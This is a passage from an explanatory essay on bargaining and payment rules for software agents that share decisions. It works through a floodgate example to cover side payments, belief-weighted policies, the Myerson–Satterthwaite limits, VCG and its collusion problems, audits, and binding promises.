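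*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, explains geometrically why the two solutions agree. Each possible outcome is a point on a plot with one axis for each agent's utility. The Pareto optimal points form the outer edge, or frontier. Without payments, the frontier's shape depends on which actions are available. With transferable utility and enough credits to pay for any move between actions, the frontier becomes flat, because agents can trade gains one for one. In the floodgate example, the frontier is a triangle whose corners each give all 5 credits to one agent, and both solutions are at its centre. Changing the traffic agent's scale stretches the triangle along one axis, but the agents still pay each other the same number of credits.

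In the essay's example, Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Without payments, both solutions give them 50 tokens each. A scale-free rule gives the same split whether Bob cares far more about the tokens or merely uses bigger numbers. If Bob can pay Alice, his willingness to pay shows that he does care more. He takes all the tokens and gives her $500 million, which leaves both far better off.

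Payments also make gross exaggeration expensive. If the traffic agent claims a loss of 30 credits from closing the gate and a gain of 60 from clearing the roads, the claimed total for clearing the roads is 56, so an equal split assigns each agent 18.67. The roads are cleared, but the traffic agent must pay 22.67 credits to the flood agent and 18.67 to the hospital agent for an action that it really values at 6. Modest exaggeration can still be profitable, and preventing it requires a different kind of payment rule. If the traffic agent claims to lose 5 instead of 3 from closing the gate, the gate closes, and under an equal split the traffic agent receives 6 credits and ends 3 ahead instead of 1.67.

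### Whether an equal split is fair

Readers of the essay disputed Alice's $500 million. One pointed out that Alice and Bob would also get $500 million each if both could exchange tokens for $10 million. If Alice gets the same amount when her tokens are almost worthless to her, her exchange rate makes no difference, which he thought unlikely to be right. The essay's author replied that any sensible joint plan would use only Bob's exchange rate, so they are dividing a billion dollars and neither can get any of it without the other. If Bob had spent heavily to obtain his exchange rate, he should recover those costs before they split the rest.

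Another reader argued that a purely rational Alice should not expect more than $1, the most she could get without payments. He compared the case to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can only accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The author replied by asking whether anyone would program a computer to accept $1 out of a billion on their behalf.

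The equal split follows from symmetry once Alice's consent is as necessary as Bob's, so the dispute is about whether needing someone's consent entitles that person to a full share. In the floodgate example, the hospital agent gains a credit when the gate closes and loses nothing, yet the equal split pays it another 0.67 for its veto.

Under the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint gain, an agent's share depends on whether it has a veto. The rule gives each agent the average amount it adds to the total over all the orders in which the agents could join. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of two agents that produce nothing alone and 10 together. Each adds 0 if it joins first and 10 if it joins last, so each gets 5. When all three floodgate agents have a veto, only the last to agree adds anything, so each gets 5/3. If the hospital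 agent had no veto, the flood and traffic agents could close the gate without it for a joint gain of 4. The Shapley value would then give those two 7/3 each and the hospital agent 1/3, so the hospital agent would pay 0.67 instead of receiving it. In practice, it could decline to pay and keep its full gain of 1.

An equal split among agents also lets an owner gain an advantage by adding agents. If the city replaces the traffic agent with two road agents, each with a veto, an equal split gives each of the four agents 1.25 credits. The two road agents together get 2.5 credits, compared with 1.67 for the single traffic agent, although the traffic is the same. A system that splits gains equally should therefore count the interests behind the agents, since an owner can create as many agents as it likes.

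Both solutions also measure gains from the fallback, so an agent that can threaten to make the fallback worse for others may get a larger share.

### Decision weight as a currency

Agents that share a decision-making system could also compensate each other with influence over its future decisions. Critch's paper shows how this arises when the parties disagree about facts. In its model, two players jointly own a machine. Each has its own utility function and its own beliefs about what the machine's sensors will report, and judges the machine's policy by those beliefs.

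Critch proves that every Pareto optimal policy follows a particular pattern. The machine starts with some pair of weights. After each observation, it multiplies each player's weight by the probability that the player had given to that observation, and it then maximises the weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities. The ratio of the weights at any time is

(*w*₁ / *w*₂) × (*P*₁ / *P*₂),

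where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities the players gave to everything observed so far. If the players share the same beliefs, the second fraction is always 1 and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole one at 30 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could have the robot give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing. No fixed pair of weights does as well for both. If the weights instead start equal and shift with what the robot sees, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 when the cake looks red, and the robot gives her the whole cake because her weight exceeds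 2/3.

The players are in effect betting their weight. Each trades influence in the cases it thinks unlikely for influence in the cases it thinks likely. Both accept willingly, but one can end up with nearly all the weight. Suppose the machine makes 100 yes-or-no observations, and 60 are "yes". Alice gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 each time, and Bob gave it 0.5. If they started with equal weight, hers is now about 7.5 times his. After 500 observations in the same proportion, it is more than 20,000 times his. A player that gave zero probability to something that then happens loses all its weight permanently.

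In the floodgate example, the traffic agent needs only 4/3 of the others' weight to have the roads cleared every time. If it assigned probability 0.6 to each of two events that occurred and the others assigned 0.5, its weight is now 1.44 times theirs, which is more than enough. Under this rule, slightly better forecasting decides the outcome, even though it has no bearing on whose losses matter more.

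The bet's appeal also depends on beliefs that cannot both be right. Alice and Bob each expect 27, but whichever colour of cake appears, one gets 30 and the other 0. Sharing would give them 20 each. If their utilities are comparable, the bet lowers the total from 40 to 30.

Critch acknowledges that the result does not guarantee each player at least its fallback, and that a policy serving only one player also counts as Pareto optimal. Players may also have reason to exaggerate their fallbacks or misreport their beliefs, and the starting weights raise the old question of how to compare the players' scales. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests extending Critch's approach by having the parties bargain from a stated baseline, with side-payments among the options.

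### Whether wealth replaces scale

Payments remove the advantage an agent gets from using large numbers, but they may give the same advantage to agents with many credits. The essay's author accepts part of this objection in the comments. A bid shows how much an agent values an item only if every agent has enough money to bid what the item is worth to it.

How much wealth matters depends on whether losing agents keep their vetoes. Suppose the traffic agent has 100 credits and the flood agent has 2, and a coordinator sells the decision to the highest bidder and keeps the money. The flood agent values winning at 11 credits, the difference between gaining 7 and losing 4, while the traffic agent values it at 9. The traffic agent wins with any bid above 2. The flood agent then loses 4 and receives nothing, which is the original problem of domination.

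With vetoes, the traffic agent cannot do this. As before, a flood agent with only 2 credits can't afford to have the gate closed. But to have the roads cleared, the traffic agent must pay the flood agent more than 4 credits. Splitting the total gain of 2 equally means paying it 4.67. The flood agent then has 6.67 credits, enough to pay for closing the gate before the next storm. That costs 5.33 and leaves it with 1.33, too little to pay for another closing.

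If this pattern continues and nobody can borrow, the gate closes only before every second storm. The agents gain 7 credits over two storms instead of 10. The flood agent is compensated each time, so wealth does not let the traffic agent impose losses on it. The flood agent's poverty still leads to the worse action half the time. (Rich agents may also be able to steer others' choices with binding promises, which is a separate problem.)

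Poverty can also affect the division, because a credit may be worth more to an agent that has few. Suppose two agents divide 100 credits, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. One agent values every credit equally. The other's utility is the square root of the credits it receives, so its first few matter most and the frontier is curved. The Nash solution gives the first agent about 67 credits and the second 33, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 62 and 38. Both solutions give less to the agent that needs its first credits more urgently. If each agent valued every credit equally, both solutions would give each agent 50.

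### Budgets, caps and floors

Equal starting budgets are the most direct response to unequal wealth. Suppose each agent starts with 20 credits and the same storm keeps returning. The flood agent pays 5.33 credits each time, so after three storms it has about 4 left. It can pay for closing the gate once more, for less than the usual price, before it runs out. Equal budgets work better when the agents face varied decisions, so that each pays in some and is paid in others. Otherwise the budgets need regular top-ups, and their size becomes a new kind of weight. Giving every agent a budget also rewards owners for creating more agents, as an equal split does.

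The case for credits is stronger when agents make many decisions together. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) notes that, in a single decision, maximising the Nash product ignores many real differences between users and so ends up allocating resources at random. The paper proposes credits called karma for repeated allocation, to maximise the Nash product over the long run. Credits that carry over can let an agent give way when little is at stake and save its influence for decisions that matter more to it. The *Economy of Meaning* draft, the source of the floodgate setting, suggests limiting how much credit any one agent can accumulate without repaying it, although that raises questions about debts between agents.

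A cap on decision weight would stop one agent from acquiring nearly all of it. If Alice's and Bob's weights could never exceed 0.6, the robot would always split the cake. Each would expect 20 instead of 27, so both would be worse off by their own beliefs. Because those beliefs contradict each other, Alice and Bob could never both have received the expected gains that the cap removes. A cap seems more harmful when the better forecaster would also make better decisions for everyone, but under Critch's rule forecasts determine whose utility counts, which is a separate matter from whose information to trust.

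Capping the weights can make the outcome depend on scale again. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that trains a language model on several rewards at once, using a form of Nash bargaining to set their weights. Each reward has a gradient, the direction in which adjusting the model raises that reward fastest, and the algorithm uses the weights to combine these gradients into one adjustment. It chooses the weights so that each weight, multiplied by the rate at which the combined adjustment improves that reward, is about 1. If one reward becomes 10 times larger, its weight falls to a tenth and the combined adjustment stays the same. For numerical stability, the algorithm also keeps every weight between a small minimum and a fixed maximum. A reward in very small units may need a weight above the maximum, in which case the cap leaves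 it with too little influence. A cap on weight therefore protects agents reliably only if they already use comparable units.

Budgets and caps limit an agent's influence, but some losses should be ruled out whatever compensation is offered. The *Economy of Meaning* draft enforces its safety and ethics limits as floors. Before the agents negotiate, its sample procedure discards any joint action that breaches a floor, so no payment can bring that action back.

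How much a floor reduces the agents' total gain depends on which action it removes. Suppose the city decides that no action may cause the flood agent a loss above 2, whatever it would receive in return. This rules out clearing the roads. If the agents can pay each other, they lose nothing, because they would have closed the gate anyway. If they can't, they return to deadlock, because the lottery relied on both actions. If the city instead limits the traffic agent's loss to 2, closing the gate is no longer allowed. The best remaining action has a total gain of 2, so this floor reduces the total gain by 3 credits per storm. That reduction may be worth accepting if the delay would hold up ambulances, but not if it would only inconvenience commuters.

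A floor resembles a fixed priority that applies only below a certain level, and agents have a reason to claim as many floors as they can. If the traffic agent could declare any delay unacceptable, it would have a veto that no payment could remove. Someone other than the agents therefore has to set the floors and check the fallback against them, since doing nothing before a severe storm may be the least safe option.

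## Payment rules when each agent's loss is private

An agent compensated for its loss has a reason to overstate that loss, and an agent that pays has a reason to understate its gain. In the floodgate example, an equal split let the traffic agent profit by claiming a loss of 5 credits instead of 3.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, identify the only incentive against such lies. A false claim makes the change less likely, and if the change doesn't happen, the liar loses whatever it would have gained. This limits exaggeration but doesn't stop it. Each agent accepts a slightly lower chance of a deal in return for a better price, and when several agents do so at once, some worthwhile deals fail.

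Payments must now cover every loss and also give each agent a reason to reveal its private figures. The payments required can exceed what the deal is worth, so deadlock can return even when the total gain is positive.

### One buyer and one seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some failures are unavoidable even with two parties, a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. The floodgate example has the same structure if we remove the hospital agent and the option of clearing the roads. The traffic agent sells its consent, so its loss corresponds to the seller's cost, and the flood agent's gain corresponds to the buyer's value.

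The theorem assumes that each agent knows its own figure, and the range and probabilities from which the other's figure comes. Every value within each range is possible, the two figures are independent, and the ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile. The agents care only about their expected gain in credits, and each can refuse to take part if, knowing its own figure, it expects to lose. Nobody outside contributes credits. Under these conditions, no procedure closes the gate whenever the gain exceeds the loss.

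The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and any other procedure the agents might use, because of the revelation principle. If agents shade their bids under some procedure, a mediator could instead ask for their true figures, work out what each would have bid, and apply the original rules to those bids. An agent with a reason to lie to the mediator would have had the same reason to bid differently in the original procedure. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for procedures in which honesty is an equilibrium.

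The proof is easiest to follow in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, where the flood agent's gain and the other agent's loss are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a procedure closes the gate whenever the gain exceeds the loss. A flood agent with a gain of 0.50 then gets a deal half the time. A flood agent with a gain of 0.51 could report 0.50 and get the same deals for the same payments, with each deal worth 0.01 more to it. To give it no reason to lie, the procedure must therefore let it expect at least 0.005 more from reporting honestly than the first agent expects.

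Adding up these steps from 0 to a gain of *g* shows that the flood agent must expect a profit of at least *g*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible gains. The same reasoning applies to the traffic agent, so the two must expect 1/3 between them. But the gate is worth closing only half the time, and the gain then exceeds the loss by 1/3 on average, so the expected total gain is 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the remaining 1/6.

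Without a subsidy, the best procedure closes the gate only if the gain exceeds the loss by at least 1/4. Because this leads to fewer deals, each agent needs a smaller profit to stay honest, 9/128 on average. The two agents' profits add up to 9/64, which is exactly the average total gain from this procedure.

Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple game that reaches this result. The two agents name prices at the same time, and if the flood agent's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a flood agent with gain *g* offers 2*g*/3 + 1/12, and a traffic agent with loss *l* asks for 2*l*/3 + 1/4. If the gain is 0.7 and the loss is 0.3, the flood agent offers 0.55, the traffic agent asks for 0.45, and the flood agent pays 0.50. If the loss is 0.5 instead, the traffic agent asks for about 0.58 and the gate stays open, although closing it would have produced a total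 gain of 0.2.

The table compares this game with three other procedures for the same example.

| Procedure | When the gate closes | Expected total gain | Outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always efficient | Gain exceeds loss | 1/6 (0.167) | 1/6 paid in |
| Split the difference | Gain exceeds loss by at least 1/4 | 9/64 (0.141) | None |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Gain is above 1/2 and loss is below 1/2 | 1/8 (0.125) | None |
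| Profit-seeking broker | Gain exceeds loss by at least 1/2 | 1/12 (0.083) | 1/24 taken out |

Splitting the difference misses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gain, because the deals that fail are small. A fixed price does slightly worse, but each agent only has to answer yes or no and has no reason to lie. The broker in the last row runs the only channel for trade between the two agents and sets the terms to maximise its own profit. It blocks more deals than private information alone requires and keeps half of the gain from the deals that go through. A company that ran a settlement platform for other owners' agents could be in this position.

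This result depends on its assumptions. If the flood agent's gain is always above 5 credits and the traffic agent's loss is always below 5, a price of 5 works every time. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. At a price of 2, every worthwhile trade then takes place. But if there is even a very small chance of the cost falling anywhere between 1 and 4 and the value anywhere between 0 and 3, no procedure is fully efficient, including a fixed price of 2.

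Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, describes Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem as showing that private information is a fundamental transaction cost, in addition to the bargaining costs Coase described. Faster communication between programs would not remove this cost.

### Why larger groups do worse

When every member of a group has a veto, private losses make agreement harder as the group grows. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that requires unanimous agreement. Each agent privately knows what a yes is worth to it, and these values are independent. They prove that, under very mild conditions, the probability of an efficient yes approaches zero as the number of agents increases. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows that a yes would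 be efficient.

*Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) models a plant whose pollution causes each neighbour a loss of either 0 or 1. Every neighbour can veto the plant. Suppose the two losses are equally likely and independent across neighbours, and the plant earns 0.75 per neighbour, from which it must pay all compensation. The expected loss is 0.5 per neighbour, so in a large group the plant's earnings almost certainly exceed the total loss.

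Let *Q* be the probability that the plant operates, and *Q*₁ the probability that it operates when one particular neighbour reports a loss of 1. A neighbour that loses 1 will consent only if its expected payment is at least *Q*₁. A neighbour that loses nothing could make the same report, so it must expect at least as much for telling the truth. The plant therefore pays at least *Q*₁ per neighbour, on average, out of an expected income of 0.75*Q*.

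For the budget to balance, *Q*₁ can be at most 0.75*Q*, which means the plant must be at least a quarter less likely to operate than usual when that neighbour reports a loss. In a group of 100, one report can have such a large effect only if the plant hardly ever operates. The next table shows the best that any voluntary procedure can do if its budget only has to balance on average.

| Neighbours | Chance that the plant is worthwhile | Highest chance that it operates |
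|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 21% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 1.6% |

Two neighbours can reach every worthwhile agreement here because only two losses are possible, as in the exception with a price of 2.

In ordinary markets, by contrast, lying becomes less profitable as more buyers and sellers trade separate items, because each has less influence on the price. In one standard example, six traders on each side are enough to capture 99.31% of the possible gains. With a joint action, an agent also loses influence as the group grows, but this makes lying safer, because its exaggerated claim is less likely to stop the project and its veto still entitles it to full compensation for whatever loss it can plausibly claim.

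Lehrer and Neeman extend the result to groups in which agents know something about their neighbours' losses but little about those of distant members. They assume that the procedure ignores who made each report, so only the distribution of reports matters. As the group grows, the outcome stops depending on what anybody reports. The group must then either stay close to the status quo or override some members' vetoes.

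They point to American oil fields as a real case. Running a field as a single unit is more efficient for its owners, and this was generally agreed. Yet in 1975, more than a century after oil was first discovered in the United States, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not completely unified. The case fits the theory, but it can't show whether the cause was private information or owners simply holding out.

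Pesendorfer argues that the weak point is the assumption that losses are independent. If a scientific finding about a pollutant changes everybody's estimate of the harm, the neighbours' losses tend to move together, and a mediator can learn something about one neighbour's loss from the others' reports. In his scheme, a neighbour that reports a high loss receives money only if everyone else also reports a high loss. A neighbour with a low loss thinks this unlikely, so it has little to gain by lying. In large groups, the scheme allows the plant to operate whenever it is worthwhile.

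However, this scheme pays neighbours nothing in most cases and a very large sum in rare ones, so the mediator must be able to cover huge swings in what it owes. Pesendorfer shows that if the budget has to balance in every case, the plant still has some chance of operating in a large group, a weaker guarantee. Lehrer and Neeman also doubt that a designer could know in enough detail how each agent's loss relates to its beliefs about the others.

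### Making truth the best strategy

If outside money is available, or agents can't refuse to take part, a family of payment rules makes honesty the best strategy whatever the other agents do. The name, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves or VCG, comes from three economists. Each agent reports its gain or loss from every joint action, and a coordinator picks the action *a*\* with the largest reported total. Agent *i* then pays

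*pᵢ* = *hᵢ* − (the other agents' reported total at *a*\*),

where *hᵢ* can be any amount that does not depend on agent *i*'s own report. A negative payment means that the agent receives money.

After paying, agent *i* is left with its true gain from *a*\*, plus the others' reported total at *a*\*, minus *hᵢ*. It can't change *hᵢ*, so it wants the action with the largest sum of its own true gain and the others' reported gains. The coordinator picks that action if agent *i* tells the truth, so lying can't improve its outcome. This holds even if the other agents lie, which makes telling the truth a dominant strategy. A programmer building an agent for such a system would not need to model the other agents.

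The Clarke version, which Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed for voting among software agents, sets *hᵢ* to the largest total the other agents could get if the coordinator ignored agent *i*. Each agent therefore pays for the harm its report causes the others. Without the flood agent, the coordinator would clear the roads, and the traffic and hospital agents would get a total of 6. With it, the gate closes and their total is −2, so the flood agent pays the difference of 8. The other two pay nothing, because the gate would close even if the coordinator ignored either of them.

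Another version of the Groves mechanism sets every *hᵢ* to 0, which is the other agents' total payoff at the fallback. Each agent then receives a net payoff equal to the whole gain.

| | Flood agent | Traffic agent | Hospital agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from closing the gate | 7 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| Money received, Clarke version | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Result | −1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Money received, whole-gain version | −2 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
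| Result | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The Clarke version picks the efficient action, but it leaves the flood and traffic agents worse off than if nothing had happened, so both would veto it. The traffic agent bears its loss uncompensated, as it does when the flood agent has fixed priority. The 8 credits charged to the flood agent also have to leave the group. If the coordinator shared them equally, each agent would receive 2.67, and the traffic agent could raise its share by claiming that clearing the roads was worth 7.9 to it instead of 6. The gate would still close, but the flood agent's charge would rise to 9.9 and the traffic agent's share to 3.30.

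The whole-gain version preserves every agent's veto but needs an outside subsidy of 10 credits to secure a gain of 5. In general, the subsidy is the total gain multiplied by one less than the number of agents. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, it averages 1/6, and their proof shows that no efficient voluntary procedure can work with a smaller average subsidy. A city might pay this for a rare, important decision, but for ordinary storms it would be cheaper to accept an occasional inefficient outcome.

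### Collusion between reporters

In a VCG system, telling the truth is the best strategy only for an agent that acts alone. Suppose that in the Clarke version, the traffic and hospital agents agree to each claim that clearing the roads is worth 20 credits. The coordinator clears the roads, and neither liar pays anything because the coordinator would have made the same choice if it had ignored either one of them. The true total gain falls from 5 to 2, and the flood agent loses 4.

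The traffic agent gains 6 instead of losing 3, while the hospital agent ends with 0 instead of 1. If the traffic agent secretly pays the hospital agent 2 credits, both profit from the scheme, which undermines a rule designed to keep public side-payments honest.

Agents can also collude to reduce a charge without changing the action. If the hospital agent claims that closing the gate is worth 9 to it instead of 1, the flood agent's charge falls from 8 to 0, and the two can share the saving. Collusion is even easier in the whole-gain version, because the city pays each of the other agents one more credit for every credit an agent adds to its claimed gain.

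An owner that runs several agents can have two of them make matching claims and collect the benefit itself, without arranging any secret payments. A coordinator that uses a VCG rule would therefore have to treat all of one owner's agents as a single reporter, and would still have to watch for deals between owners.

### Balancing the budget in advance

The expected-externality rule, which Kenneth Arrow proposed, as did Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, avoids the subsidy. It pays an agent according to the effect that its report would have on the others on average, instead of the effect it has in the case at hand. Let *Eᵢ* be the total gain that the other agents can expect, given agent *i*'s report, if they are all honest. Agent *i* then receives

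*Eᵢ* − (the average of *Eⱼ* over the other agents *j*).

The other agents fund each agent's reward in equal shares, so the payments always sum to zero. An agent can influence its own reward but not the amount it pays toward the others' rewards. Its reward plus its own expected gain equals the group's total expected gain, so the agent does best by helping the coordinator choose the efficient action.

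In the uniform example, if the flood agent reports a gain of *g*, the gate closes with probability *g*, and the traffic agent loses *g*/2 on average when it does. The flood agent's *E* is therefore −*g*²/2. By similar reasoning, the traffic agent's *E* is (1 − *l*²)/2, so the flood agent pays the traffic agent *g*²/2 + (1 − *l*²)/2. With a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 0.3, this payment is 0.7, the flood agent's entire gain. Adding a fixed payment of 1/4 from the traffic agent to the flood agent makes the rule symmetrical without changing either agent's incentives. The flood agent then ends 0.25 ahead and the traffic agent 0.15 ahead.

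The budget balances, the action is always efficient, and honest reporting is an equilibrium. But as Myerson and Satterthwaite point out, an agent that already knows its own gain or loss may expect to do worse than with no deal. In the symmetrical version, a flood agent with a gain near 0 expects to lose 1/12, because it pays towards the traffic agent's reward and gets little in return. Flood agents with gains below about 0.41 would refuse to take part, as would traffic agents with losses above about 0.59.

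The city can get efficient decisions without a subsidy if the agents commit to the rule at the start of the storm season, before they learn their figures, and cannot withdraw later. At that point each agent expects to gain 1/12 from the rule, so both would sign up. Some agents will regret signing once they see the forecast, so the commitment must be enforced.

The rule also requires more knowledge than VCG does. The coordinator must know how likely each possible gain and loss is, and each agent must expect the others to be honest. If the flood agent thinks the traffic agent exaggerates, honesty may no longer be its best strategy. (Agents that face many decisions together can also keep one another honest by linking those decisions, for example by limiting how often each may claim a large loss.)

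A large group that gives up vetoes may not need payments. *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms* (Ledyard and Palfrey, 1990) studies a project of fixed size in a group whose members either value it highly or do not. If overall welfare does not depend on who bears the cost, the group can reach the efficient decision by voting with the right threshold and then drawing lots for who pays. However, the members chosen to pay may lose more than the project is worth to them. If members can refuse to take part, a large group will never build the project unless everyone knows that each member would accept the lottery.

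### How the fallback changes what is possible

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting, one party owns the whole object. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied partners who each own a share of an object that one of them will take over. They found that if the partners' values are independent and come from the same distribution, an efficient voluntary procedure with no subsidy always exists when the shares are equal and never exists when one partner owns everything.

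A sole owner knows it will be a seller, so it always wants to exaggerate how much it values the object, while a buyer always wants to understate its value. A partner with half the object may end up buying the other half or selling its own, so if it overstates its value, it may have to buy at too high a price. The partner that gains least from taking part expects, on average, neither to buy nor to sell. It has no incentive to lie in either direction, so it needs no reward for honesty.

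Cramton and colleagues also designed a bidding game that works whenever any procedure can. Each partner makes a bid, the highest bidder takes the object, and everyone pays their own bid minus the average of the others' bids. Suppose two partners with equal shares value an object at 0.7 and 0.3, and each regards the other's value as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, each bids half the square of its value, so the bids are 0.245 and 0.045. The first partner takes the object and pays the second 0.2. The first ends with 0.5, up from the 0.35 its half share was worth, and the second ends with 0.2, up from 0.15. If the shares are unequal, the partners make fixed side-payments before the bidding to compensate the larger shareholders.

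The shares can be far from equal. With two partners and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, one partner can own up to 79% of the object. The limit rises to 82% with 20 partners and 88% with 200. But whoever sets the opening side-payments must know the distribution of values.

Their work began with a plan by the US Federal Communications Commission to award mobile-phone licences by lottery. Each applicant's chance of winning amounted to an equal share in a licence. The applicants would have done better to join together, claim the licence and use the bidding game to decide who would own it. Letting the lottery winner resell the licence does not solve the problem, because the winner becomes a sole owner.

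A floodgate can't be divided into shares, but a fallback lottery can serve the same purpose. Suppose that if talks fail, the city closes the gate with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it open. The flood agent might then pay to have the gate closed for certain, or accept money to have it left open for certain. In the uniform example, an efficient voluntary procedure with a balanced budget exists if *p*(1 − *p*) is at least 1/6, that is, if *p* is between about 0.21 and 0.79. The upper limit matches the 79% limit for two partners.

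*A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)* (Segal and Whinston, 2011) gives a more general way to choose the fallback. When agents' private information is independent, every agent will take part if the fallback is a lottery that produces each outcome as often as the procedure does. In the uniform example, an efficient procedure closes the gate half the time, so a fair coin toss works as the fallback.

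The same difficulty with vetoes appears in many other settings. Segal and Whinston's *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* shows that efficient bargaining is impossible for a wide class of rights. One of its conditions is that an agent might be of a type whose participation doesn't change the efficient action, but whose refusal leaves the others in the worst possible position. A traffic agent with a veto and a loss of 1 is such a type. The efficient action is to leave the gate open whether or not the agent joins the talks, and no other type of traffic agent would be harder to buy out.

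The lottery makes agreement easier by removing some of the traffic agent's protection. With a fair coin toss as the fallback, any efficient balanced procedure that the flood agent would accept leaves the traffic agent, on average, at least 1/8 worse off than if the gate always stayed open. At *p* = 0.21, the average drops to only about 0.02, but the burden is uneven. A traffic agent whose private loss is 1 expects to be about 0.19 worse off, entirely because of payments to keep the gate open, since the gate would never close in that case.

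No choice of lottery avoids this trade-off, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that a balanced procedure cannot be efficient and also leave every agent expecting at least as much as it would get with the gate open. A city that wants to fully protect the traffic agent must accept some failed deals or pay a subsidy.

### Auditing reported losses

These limits all assume that nobody can check an agent's figures. In the floodgate case, the city can measure traffic delays after the storm and compare them with the loss the traffic agent reported. Under an equal split among three agents, the traffic agent gains two-thirds of a credit for each credit it overstates, as long as the gate still closes. If the city audits one storm in five, it must charge more than 3.33 credits per credit overstated to make lying unprofitable. The agent must also have enough credits to pay the penalty.

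Honest forecasts can turn out wrong, so comparing reported and measured losses for a single storm can mislead. Suppose closing the gate costs the traffic agent either 1 or 5 credits, with equal probability. An honest agent reports an expected loss of 3, and half the time it will appear to have overstated its loss by 2. Comparing averages over many storms is safer. After 100 independent storms, the average measured loss would typically be within about 0.2 of 3, so an agent that always claimed 5 would stand out.

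The city could instead base compensation on the measured loss rather than the traffic agent's report. The traffic agent would then have no reason to exaggerate before the storm, but also no reason to reroute vehicles during it, since the flood agent would pay for every delay. A standard payment based on rainfall and the number of vehicles would preserve the incentive to reroute, because the traffic agent could keep whatever it saved. But the payment would sometimes be less than the actual loss, so the agent might still refuse a deal.

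Measurement also leaves part of an agent's loss private. Sensors can count minutes of delay, but they cannot measure how many credits a minute is worth to the agent's owner. If the city sets a fixed rate per minute, agents have less room to lie, but the city may undercompensate an owner with urgent deliveries.

An audit is least useful for actions that the agents rejected. The traffic agent tried to raise the shared Clarke charge by lying about the value of clearing the roads, but the gate closed as planned, so no measurement from that storm would reveal the lie. The city could check such a claim only against a simulation or earlier storms in which it had cleared the roads.

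## What goes wrong with unlimited promises

Agents that know each other's gains and losses exactly and always keep their word can still reach a poor outcome if each is free to promise any payments it likes. The deals in earlier sections took effect only when everyone involved agreed to them, but an agent can make a promise without anyone else's agreement. For example, the flood agent can announce that it will pay 4 credits if the gate closes, which changes the other agents' incentives. Each agent will therefore look for promises that steer the others towards the outcome it prefers, which may not be the efficient one.

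### The two-stage model

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; journal version 2005) sets out the standard model of this problem. In the first stage, all the agents simultaneously announce outcome-contingent promises, which are binding offers to pay stated amounts if the agents take stated actions. In the second stage, they see one another's promises and choose their actions. The promises can be of any size.

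Let *x* be the actions the agents take, *vᵢ*(*x*) agent *i*'s payoff before any payments, and *tᵢⱼ*(*x*) the amount that *i* has promised to pay *j* if *x* happens. Agent *i* ends up with

*uᵢ* = *vᵢ*(*x*) + (the sum of *tⱼᵢ*(*x*) − *tᵢⱼ*(*x*) over all other agents *j*).

Promised amounts cannot be negative, so no agent can threaten to take money from another. But an agent can promise to pay others if it takes a certain action itself, which gives it a reason to avoid that action and so lets it commit in advance to avoiding it.

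### Two agents and a public good

In Jackson and Wilkie's main example, two agents each decide whether to contribute one unit to something that benefits both. The first unit is worth 4 to each agent, the second is worth another 3 to each, and contributing a unit costs the contributor 5. The table gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second contributes | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
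| First contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| First does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so both end with 0 although they could have had 2 each.

Promises seem to solve the problem. Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2 if the other contributes. When both contribute, the payments cancel out and each agent still has 2. An agent that stopped contributing would gain 2 but lose the other's payment of 2, so it would be no better off.

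| | Second contributes | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| First contributes | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| First does not | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Contributing is now at least as good as not contributing in every case, so the efficient outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Starting with Guttman in 1978, economists used matching offers like these to show how voluntary contributions could be efficient.

Jackson and Wilkie then ask whether an agent would want to make the matching promise. Suppose the second agent makes it, but the first instead promises to pay the second 1.1 for each unit that either of them contributes.

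| | Second contributes | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| First contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| First does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

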